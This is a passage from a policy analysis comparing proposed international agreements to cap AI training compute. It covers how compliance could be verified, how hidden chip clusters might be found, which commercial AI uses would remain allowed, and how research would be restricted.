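If 0.32 percent of the records were false, 940 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the site. This calculation assumes that each record covers the same amount of chip time and that a rerun always exposes a false record. The second assumption is optimistic because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same output twice.

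An operator might also leave a job out of the records. Cankaya and colleagues address this with a device on every cable that leads out of the data centre. The device computes a hash of everything that passes, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep the hashes and can later ask the operator, who stores the data, for the data behind any of them. A secure facility then checks that data against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive.

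The design makes it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building through those cables, but it does not directly stop the work. Inspectors would also have to watch the building for other connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so somebody should build one.

The trusted data centre is a bigger obstacle because it would receive code and model weights, which in a tense period might be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

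### Devices on the chips

A secure processor could sit beside each AI chip in a box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, count operations or stop the chip when a licence expires. It might do this without revealing the code to inspectors.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They thought building the same security into new chips might take three to five years. The two years have passed, and Cankaya and colleagues still designed their system to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. They cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

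Article VII also allows mechanisms that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could use them against the other. This should make the mechanisms easier to accept, but it also makes them useless in a dispute between the two countries.

### Switching the chips off

If the technical body decides that its methods don't give enough assurance, the operator must power down the chips, and inspectors or other approved checks must confirm that they stay off. Powering down chips works today and is easy to check. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

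Powering down a site is also very expensive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes it as a last resort because it ends the income from running existing models. For states that distrust the monitoring, the paper's alternative is full visibility into every job on the chips. A government facing either choice would have a strong reason to press the technical body to call its ordinary methods good enough. The United States and China could also veto an order to power down their own sites.

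The methods differ in what they can establish and in how ready they are:

| Method | What it can show or ensure | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Available |
| Power measurements | Whether a chip's work resembles the declared work | Tested on single chips |
| Slow connections | That groups of chips cannot easily train together | Small prototype |
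| Traffic fingerprints | Whether the operator's records match the traffic | Design |
| Reruns | Whether a declared job took place | Needs a trusted data centre |
| Devices on chips | What a chip computed, with the option of stopping it | Needs development |
| Switching off | That a chip does no work | Available |

Harack and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. Scher and Thiergart judged the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed to be years from ready. The two assessments are compatible because, as Scher and Thiergart stress, physical access can often replace missing technology. An agreement that began soon would therefore depend mainly on people working on site.

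The draft's exception for military and intelligence sites would replace some foreign inspectors with automated checks, which still need work. This would weaken verification at the sites where a state that wanted to cheat would presumably do so. Barnett adds that governments may be unwilling to let anyone track the chips in military data centres at all. Scher and colleagues include the exception to make the agreement acceptable, but admit that unequal treatment could look unfair. Powering down a military cluster and letting inspectors verify that it is off might be the only arrangement that satisfies both sides at first.

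### What the other drafts provide

Miotti's 2023 treaty contains no inspection procedure. States promise to negotiate a protocol, which postpones every question discussed above. Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on audits of companies, and its outline does not specify how to search for hidden clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the measures in the other four drafts. A "yes" means only that a draft includes some measure of that kind:

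| Measure | MIRI draft | Pause Button paper | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Measurements outside the chip | Yes | – | – | – |
| Reruns of declared work | Yes | – | – | – |
| Cryptographic proof of training | – | – | – | Yes |
| Limits on connections | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
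| Switches that disable chips | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Satellite and aerial searches | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Monitoring of power consumption | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | – | – | – |

Aguirre's plan would rely on chips and cryptography for checks that the MIRI draft assigns to human inspectors. If the technology worked, operators would have to admit fewer foreign inspectors. Until it does, Aguirre's plan has fewer other ways to check clusters than the MIRI draft.

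The larger gap, shown at the bottom of the table, is in finding hidden facilities. Neither the Pause Button paper nor *Keep the Future Human* lists a measure for this. Checks on declared chips cannot fill the gap because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, they cannot rule out work in a secret data centre.

### Challenge inspections

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, a state with credible information about dangerous AI work at a site may ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees by consensus, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting state and the host state must approve the inspectors. The Council can order at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one state, unless it agrees to change the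 limit.

Twenty-four hours is a sensible period for finding hardware, because nobody could easily remove thousands of chips in a day with officials at the gate. It is less suitable for proving what the chips have been doing, because people can delete files much faster than they can move servers. The 24 hours also begin only when the Council calls for the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision.

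The annual limit protects states from harassment, but it means inspectors need intelligence to narrow the search first. If a country had 200 suspicious buildings and one contained a hidden cluster, 20 random inspections would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use about as much electricity as very large data centres. If these visits counted as challenge inspections, inspectors would use up the year's allowance on smelters in any country with more than 20 of them.

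The need for consensus is a more serious weakness. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could block any inspection of its own territory or an ally's. If Japan had evidence about a site in China, for example, China could still block the inspection, however good the evidence.

Scher and colleagues modelled this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote against them. A two-member council can't copy that rule directly, but it could deny each member a vote on inspections of its own territory and let the inspected state cover equipment unrelated to AI. The two governments might refuse to join on those terms, but the drafters call a credible threat of detection critical, and their rule removes much of that threat for the two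 countries most able to build superintelligence.

### What the two powers could find out for themselves

The draft partly makes up for the veto with separate American and Chinese verification efforts, each combining the country's own intelligence with what the technical body learned. All states would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other lawful means of observation, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 contains similar promises.

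Unlike a challenge inspection, these efforts don't require either government to get the other's permission. They also protect each power against a careless or biased technical body. If Chinese analysts found an undeclared site in the United States and Washington refused an inspection, the refusal would itself be informative.

Evidence that Washington was hiding something in a building would not prove that it was a training run, because it might be an unrelated military secret. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on some of their rivals' activities, including work inside military facilities. Barnett points out that even a state that has honestly tracked all its chips must convince its rivals that no significant number remains hidden. National intelligence can therefore produce well-founded suspicions that states have no agreed way to settle. Other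 states would be worse off, because few have comparable intelligence services.

People who work on a secret project could sometimes confirm that it exists. Article X protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with their families. States must prevent retaliation, and confidentiality contracts cannot forbid such reports. The technical body would run secure channels that informants could use anonymously, and states would offer asylum. Scher and colleagues added these rules because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent protection. On asylum, they cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

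A large secret project needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might share the drafters' fears about superintelligence. But a government running such a project is unlikely to protect the people who expose it, so the asylum clause matters more than the domestic protections. The drafters also consider paying informants, but note that a government might see this as paying its citizens to betray their country.

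### How many chips can anyone find?

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well outsiders could find undeclared clusters of different sizes. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them, about 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

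An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, or about three million. That figure understates what a government could find, because Epoch had looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, and a government could demand records that Epoch never saw.

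Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. If each chip matched an H100, a million of them could reach even the highest ban threshold, 10²⁷ FLOP, in about 12 days. But gathering a million chips at one site unnoticed would be extraordinarily difficult, so the realistic danger is a much smaller cluster.

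Satellites can find the largest sites. A 10-megawatt cluster, or about 10,000 H100s, needs industrial cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment of a 1-megawatt cluster resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a building with a 100-kilowatt cluster has little to distinguish it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that level. Because the test included so few small sites, the exact boundary is uncertain.

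Electricity records have a similar limit, and even for large sites they don't show whether the power is going to an AI cluster or something else. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use hundreds of megawatts, and factories also run day and night. An unusual electricity bill still gives inspectors a reason to visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most clusters of about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state is actively hiding its clusters, they cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. MIRI's registration threshold is 16 H100s, 1/625 of the size below which detection becomes much harder.

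That difference matters because smaller clusters can still train large models. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility with Scher and colleagues' timetable for finding clusters after an agreement begins:

| H100s in the cluster | Visibility from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When states should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
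| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Resembles other large buildings | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Few outward signs | About 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | Not studied | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable sets priorities cleverly, roughly by how long each cluster would need to break the ban. However, it does not match Article V, which gives states 120 days to locate every covered cluster. In the appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s is expected to continue for two years. The appendix's dates are more realistic, and negotiators could adopt them.

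### MIRI's case for a lower line

Scher and colleagues estimate that the smallest cluster intelligence services could detect is about 10,000 H100s, the same figure Koopmanschap and Barten give. They do not claim that satellites can find a cluster of 16 chips. To find clusters below 10,000 H100s, they would rely on each government's power over people and companies on its own territory.

A government can order owners to report their clusters and check their answers against several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. It can interview the technicians who build data centres, send in the police or pose as a buyer on the black market. It can also offer owners money or cheap electricity to move their chips into a monitored facility. Even with these measures, the drafters expect a limit of 16 to be challenging.

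These powers make it plausible to enforce the low threshold against private companies. Owners of a few dozen chips usually bought them from an ordinary dealer, and most would rather declare them than risk a police investigation. The powers are much less useful against a government hiding its own cluster, because it controls the police and the records.

For that case, Scher and colleagues would let foreign inspectors check samples of the sales data. They argue that even a secret state programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Smuggling weakens this argument, and they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They therefore want intelligence services to watch the black market, and they rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten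 are less hopeful about small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

Several small sites working together would be harder to find than one large site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends responses including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten are cautious about their figure. It is based on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. They did not study deliberate concealment in depth, or ask how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. MIRI's reply depends on that last question.

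If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the danger from hidden clusters should be greatest when an agreement begins, because nobody can add to a hidden stock afterward and AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years. This assumes that better algorithms don't make the old chips more useful as they age.

Until then, a higher ban threshold would give informers and investigators more time to find a hidden cluster before it broke the ban.

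## What could companies and their customers go on doing?

Most of the work inspectors would find in a declared data centre is ordinary business, such as running chatbots or renting out chips. The drafts differ on how much of it could continue, especially when it involves existing models.

The table compares six jobs by size alone. The existing model in the first two rows is about the size of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

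| Job | MIRI draft | 2023 treaty | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | Pause Button paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving an existing model | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning it for a client (6 × 10²⁰ FLOP) | Allowed | Banned | Licence if it adds capabilities | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training a medical model (5 × 10²³ FLOP) | Needs approval | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
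| Training a self-driving model (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Banned without a carve-out | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Renting out 1,000 H100s | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed | Licence and customer checks | Allowed | Allowed with customer checks |
| Simulating the climate on 1,000 H100s | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed | Licence | Allowed | Allowed |

*A Narrow Path* would require the data centre running any of these jobs to have its own licence if it was faster than about 100 H100s. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow all six and require audits of developers above a threshold chosen by negotiators.

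### Serving existing models

Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep selling access to every model it had when the agreement began, with no cap on how many answers those models gave. It would still own its chips, though it might have to use them remotely if they were in a small covered cluster.

Scher and colleagues see this freedom as a reason for states to join, since only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Customers in other countries could still rent monitored chips inside member states or pay to use models running there. Cutting off both kinds of access is a possible later step, according to the notes to the draft.

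Customers might still notice a difference. To make training easier to rule out, the Coalition Technical Body could limit how fast chips calculate, read their memory or exchange data. A limit on data exchange should matter little for a chatbot, but a limit on calculation or memory speed would mean slower answers or more chips per customer.

The rule would also protect today's leading companies from competition. A company that had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could sell it for as long as the agreement lasted, while a newcomer could use no more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a rival, which would cost about $1 million at the price MIRI uses. Open models reduce this protection, because anyone with enough chips can download one and sell access to it.

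Aguirre would limit the speed of inference directly, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with a trillion parameters could generate:

10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10¹² FLOP per token) = 50 million tokens/s

At 50 tokens a second each, that would serve a million people at once. Whether a popular chatbot would ever reach the cap depends on how regulators count copies. Keep the Future Human applies the cap to a system of connected neural networks and other software. Thousands of separate copies, each talking to its own customers, are arguably not one system. If regulators count them as one, the cap limits how popular a product can become, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

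One mechanism in the Pause Button paper could interrupt AI services, even though the paper has no inference cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", a version of Aguirre's metering in which chips stop or slow down when their licence runs out. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can unlock later by buying a licence. A chip that only counts operations would restrict inference as well as training, so a hospital's AI medical assistant could fail because somebody forgot to renew a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest approving renewals automatically in normal conditions, which would avoid most such accidents.

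*A Narrow Path* proposes that cloud providers and developers shut down a model in an emergency. One reader worried that a company would hesitate because shutting down its own product is expensive. The reader would give the regulator the power to shut models down, and let companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly. That seems better, although customers who had built products on the model would presumably want compensation too.

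### Fine-tuning for a client

Ordinary commercial fine-tuning is tiny by the standards of these drafts. Suppose a law firm wants a model that drafts contracts in its own style, and has 100,000 old contracts of 10,000 words each. That is a billion words, or roughly 1.3 billion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on all of them once would take:

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (1.33 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

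This is about an eighteenth of the MIRI draft's oversight threshold. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in about ten hours, and at MIRI's price it would cost about $560. The firm would need 18 times as many contracts before inspectors had to approve the run. Reinforcement learning can take much more computation because the model has to attempt each task many times, so a supplier that trains agents for complicated office work could reach the threshold sooner.

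A customer that only gives the model better instructions or a searchable library of documents isn't training it, so the MIRI draft's limits wouldn't apply.

*A Narrow Path* might require the law firm's supplier to get an application licence, because the firm's model drafts contracts better than before and so, on a strict reading, has gained a capability. A ControlAI policy brief based on the plan would grant some of these licences automatically. Without automatic approval, a regulator would face thousands of similar applications and have little time for the few that mattered.

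### Medical models and self-driving cars

The MIRI draft allows carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and anything else the head of the technical body considers safe. A carve-out can either let a run exceed the ban threshold under the technical body's oversight or give runs between the two thresholds a presumption of approval.

Under the presumption, the developer of the medical model in the table, which uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP, would still have to submit its plans but could expect approval. The self-driving model uses five times the ban threshold, so it would need the stronger kind of carve-out. The draft sets no upper limit on such a run.

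Carve-outs make sense because a program that steers a car or finds tumours in scans can become very good at its task without learning to write software or plan a research project, so judging it by its FLOP total would exaggerate the danger. But "medical technology" could also describe a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and developers usually build one from a general language model. A company that wanted to train a large general model could add medical journals to its training data and apply for the carve-out.

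The draft's rules on research use a better test, exempting work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Article IV could use the same words for carve-outs, and the technical body could check whether a model qualifies by testing the finished model on tasks outside medicine. It could also inspect the training data beforehand, since a model trained only on scans is unlikely to learn much about anything else.

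Carve-outs would be valuable, so governments would fight over them. The American and Chinese vetoes also apply to carve-outs, and both countries have companies developing self-driving cars. A European or Japanese carmaker that wanted a carve-out would therefore depend on the goodwill of both governments.

The text also leaves unclear whether a carve-out would let hospitals exceed the separate limit for post-training when they adapt an existing model. A run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP on such a model would be below the main limit but above the post-training limit. Article IV allows a carve-out to exceed the main limit but doesn't mention the post-training limit. The drafters presumably meant carve-outs to cover both, because adapting an existing model is often cheaper than training a new one.

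Aguirre's proposal needs no exceptions for these products, because both training runs are far below the size he would ban. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would remain under existing road-safety rules and not face his strict liability. A personal assistant that was general and autonomous but weak would also face lighter liability. This approach suits carmakers and hospitals better than a system of exceptions, if regulators can tell a weak assistant from a strong one.

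### Renting out chips

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and a customer who wants to train a forbidden model may prefer renting to buying. The main remedy is modeled on banks' duty to check who their customers are before opening an account, known as "know your customer" or KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government impose a similar duty on companies that rent out computing for AI. Microsoft had already proposed the idea.

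Al Ramiah and colleagues describe in some detail how cloud companies would check their customers. Customers who want more than a set amount of computing would have to prove their identity, describe their project and confirm that it follows the safety rules. The cloud company would check their names against international sanctions lists, log their computing use, refuse large orders from unverified customers and report suspicious requests. Regulators would inspect the records. Penalties would range from fines to criminal prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

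The version connected with *A Narrow Path* attaches the duty to the compute licence. In the American edition of its brief, ControlAI would require licence holders to track their hardware and check their customers, and it proposes the same licence to the British government. A student who rents one chip for an afternoon would fall below any sensible threshold in the Pause Button scheme, whereas ControlAI mentions no minimum order in its summary of the licence.

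Customer checks identify who is renting computing power, but they can miss an illegal training run that is split across several cloud companies. A developer could train a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at one company, then copy the weights to a second company and later a third, using the same amount at each. The total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the Pause Button limit, yet each company would see a legal job from a properly identified customer. To detect this, the companies would have to share their records or send them to one regulator that could add them up.

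The MIRI draft would require more information about the computing job and so relies less on the customer's identity. But cloud companies would have to declare their customers' work, and inspectors might repeat it. A bank that rents chips to detect fraud would have to accept that its program, and perhaps some of its records, might end up in an inspection facility. Scher and colleagues want secure and narrow inspection methods for this reason, but cloud contracts would need to warn customers, and some customers would buy their own small clusters instead.

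Aguirre claims his system could work with much less access. Chips would report how much they calculate, and nobody would need to see the data or the model. He expects the duties to fall on a handful of large companies. This is attractive to customers, but counting operations reveals little about a small but dangerous job.

### Other computing, and the military

Banks, shops and websites run mostly on ordinary processors, which the MIRI draft wouldn't require anyone to register. It also wouldn't restrict sales of these chips between member states. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and say that it shouldn't cover spellcheckers or image recognition.

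Companies that use AI chips for work other than AI would have more trouble. Engineers simulate car crashes on them and climate scientists model the atmosphere, but any cluster of more than 16 H100s would be subject to inspection regardless of its use. Restricting the number formats the chips can use is one way to make the inspections lighter. Many physical simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training works well with 16 bits or fewer. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. If its owner agreed to lock it into 64-bit arithmetic, these simulations would run as before, but training would become very slow.

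The draft also calls for states to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. Many data centres house both, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that separating them could be more trouble than inspecting a mixed building.

The draft's lighter inspections for military and intelligence sites would depend partly on how likely a site is to be used for AI, since an army might own a large cluster for other purposes. The ban on large training runs would still apply. The number-format lock might help at these sites because it does not reveal what the army is simulating.

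The draft applies these lighter inspections to whole clusters, and commercial companies also host secret government work. A cloud company could therefore take a small military contract and ask for lighter inspections of the entire cluster. To prevent this, the technical body could require companies to run secret work on a separate cluster and apply the normal rules to the rest.

### Is it safe to leave inference free?

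The MIRI draft can leave customers a lot of freedom because Scher and colleagues assumed that running an existing model is not very dangerous. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs didn't "obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They added that governments would have to control inference as well as training if AI could substantially automate its own development.

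Automated research could undo the FLOP limit. At the pace that Scher and colleagues cite, it takes about two years for better algorithms to make up for a tenfold cut in computation. If AI systems doing the research doubled that pace, it would take little more than one year. The extra progress would come from running models, without any illegal training run.

The assumption is partly out of date because it concerned the models of August 2025. The draft would let people keep using whatever models existed on the day it took effect. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and companies release better ones every few months. Each release before the agreement begins adds to the models that anyone may run freely.

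There are also signs that AI agents have become a normal part of AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan published in November for slowing AI companies down, proposes records with one field for the AI agent that started each research job and another for the research jobs that each internal use of a model launched. Companies would hardly need these fields if people still started all the experiments. The fields are evidence of what two forecasters expect auditors to find, but they don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

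However, an AI that does research still has to test its ideas, and in machine learning that usually means training something. In Dean and Larsen's example of an AI company that isn't slowing down, research into better capabilities takes about two thirds of the company's computing. If experiments need that much, limiting them would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones. The MIRI draft limits them only above 10²² FLOP. An AI agent could try thousands of ideas in smaller runs without asking anybody, although the separate ban on some kinds of research would make many of those runs illegal.

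On balance, a negotiator in December 2026 shouldn't rely on the 2025 assumption that running models speeds up research only modestly under tight limits on experiments. It may still be true, but the drafters were judging particular models, and the models now in question are different.

Controlling inference would be hard. Many AI companies already watch for customers who want help with biological weapons, and they could watch for AI research too. But a request for a better training algorithm looks much like any other request for programming help. Companies also can't watch people who run open models on their own chips. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so it fits on an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s.

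The other drafts contain partial solutions. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, which addresses the danger directly, but a regulator would have to detect violations. Compliance with Aguirre's speed cap is easier to check, but at 10²⁰ FLOP/s the trillion-parameter model described earlier could run a million research agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. A cap meant to stop automated research would have to be far lower, which would affect customers.

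### Reporting where a company's computing goes

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, made two proposals for "pacing", which means delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. Neither proposal is a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that AI companies should regularly publish how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers, and have outside auditors check the figures.

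Dean and Larsen describe how a company would log every job on its chips, recording the time used, the type of chip and the person or program responsible. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. A customer's conversation also counts if the company later trains on it. About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of work in each category, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work.

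In one example, a company that isn't pacing uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and another 2 percent for customer conversations that feed into training. All other customer use takes 19 percent. With pacing, the combined share for capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 percent, and the share for customers rises to 51 percent.

A limit on training runs could miss this difference completely. Suppose the company has 100,000 H100s, working at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In two weeks, 66 percent of them could perform:

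66,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 1,209,600 s ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company could divide this computing into 79 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each, all far below the 10²⁷ FLOP ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. It wouldn't need a training licence either. A report on how the company divides its computing would show the whole 66 percent, including what it used to run any AI agents that designed the experiments.

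Lifland adds that delaying large runs while research continues creates a "software overhang", in which companies accumulate better algorithms that they aren't yet allowed to use at full scale. Capabilities could jump when a government finally approved a large run, and somebody might steal the algorithms before then. The higher limits carry more of this risk than the MIRI draft, which also restricts the research.

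These reports also have weaknesses. A company might misclassify research as customer service, or do research on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland notes that it could also buy answers from a competitor's model and use them for research. Some customers' contracts forbid the AI company to keep their conversations. For those customers, Dean and Larsen's log would record only how much they used, so an auditor couldn't read the conversations to see whether a customer was a rival laboratory.

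Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they hope to keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the company with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. An error of that size is small enough to tell 66 percent from 20 percent, but too large to enforce MIRI's ban. The two kinds of rule would work well together, because inspectors could look for single large runs while auditors watched the total.

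They also suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial statements or another form where false figures carry real penalties. A government could require such reports now, without an agreement with China.

### What the limits would cost

There are no good estimates of what the agreement would cost. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would give up some useful AI, but they give no figure. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared AI with CFCs, the gases that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time, compared with $4 trillion for NVIDIA's shares. The second figure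 is 400 times the first, but it is a company's value rather than the size of a market. Scher roughly guessed that the AI industry is around 30 times larger than the CFC market was.

NVIDIA's share price is also a poor measure of what customers would lose. Investors pay for NVIDIA partly because they expect companies to keep buying chips for ever larger training runs, and the MIRI draft would end those runs. People who use today's models would keep them and might get better service. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing available for customers grows to about two and a half times its former size. It is uncertain whether companies could sell that much more of an ageing product.

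In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects companies under a cap to invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised, which might leave more room for start-ups. That is plausible with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but under the stricter MIRI draft, many of the improvements he has in mind would need permission or be illegal. The largest loss under that draft would therefore be the products that nobody gets to build, whose value is also the hardest to estimate.

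## Which AI research would remain allowed?

Under a limit on training compute, a company can still train more capable models by finding more efficient methods. If its researchers halve the number of operations needed for a given level of ability, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces what used to take 2 × 10²⁴. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training, and goes much further in this than the other drafts.

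Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They fear that if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they don't want governments to monitor those computers. They worry especially about sudden jumps, because there may be little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a way to build AI that needs far less hardware than neural networks do, which would make counting chips ineffective.

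The drafters think much more efficient training methods probably remain to be discovered, because people learn from far less data than language models need.

### What the MIRI draft restricts

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training at scattered, unmonitored sites or for evading the FLOP limits
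- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

The draft covers chips because better ones would make inspection harder. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, so it is easier to hide. A simpler way of making chips could also produce ones that nobody tracks.

The technical body's Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled work could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and let the division review it. Prohibited work would have to stop, and states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The draft has no criteria for choosing between the two classes, so a researcher could not tell from the text whether a restricted project needed monitoring or was illegal.

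Research on specific applications would remain allowed if it did not advance general cognitive capabilities. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

The restrictions on chips may do more damage outside AI than the negligible amount Scher and colleagues hope for. A ban on improving the manufacturing processes that phone chips share with AI chips would hold back phones too. Classifying most of this work as controlled, instead of banning it, would do less harm.

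The article and its commentary also differ on how much to restrict. The article covers methods with "significant" or "dramatic" effects, while the commentary's proposed ban covers all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. Small improvements compound, so five methods that each cut computation by 20 percent would together cut it by about two thirds. The commentary's version would therefore protect the training limits better, but it would cover much of ordinary machine-learning research.

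### Small runs and the list of approved techniques

Nobody has to report or get permission for a training run below 10²² FLOP. This allows serious experiments, such as training a model with eight billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, which takes about 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The restrictions on research apply to projects of any size. A student who tested a prohibited training method on a laptop would break the rules, although inspectors would have no reason to check the laptop.

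A training run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the technical body's list of approved techniques. The draft's definition of methods includes network designs, ways of splitting text into tokens, ways of choosing or generating data, and ways of dividing the work among chips.

Suppose a university group invents a training method that the division has not prohibited. The group could test it only in runs below 10²² FLOP until the technical body added it to the list. Some methods that work well in small models fail in larger ones, and the group could not run a larger experiment to find out whether its method does. The technical body could allow that experiment by approving a technique for a single monitored run and deciding afterwards whether to list it. The draft doesn't explain how to apply for a place on the list, what evidence an applicant needs or how long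 a decision may take.

A method might also be kept off the list if it produced a more capable model from the same computation, because approving it would weaken the limits. The list would therefore consist mostly of the training methods in use when the agreement began. Biologists and climate scientists could do a great deal with those methods, but research on training itself would slow sharply. A technique that made models easier to understand without making them more capable would have the best chance of approval.

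The list simplifies inspectors' work because they need to check only whether a technique is on it, rather than judge on the spot whether an unfamiliar one is dangerous. An unlisted method in a company's code would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

### How the other drafts treat research

Miotti's 2023 treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that makes AI cheaper to develop or more capable, but does not ban such advances. States would instead review the computing thresholds at least once a year. Researchers could keep looking for better algorithms, unless they were trying to build human-level AI, which the treaty prohibits at any size.

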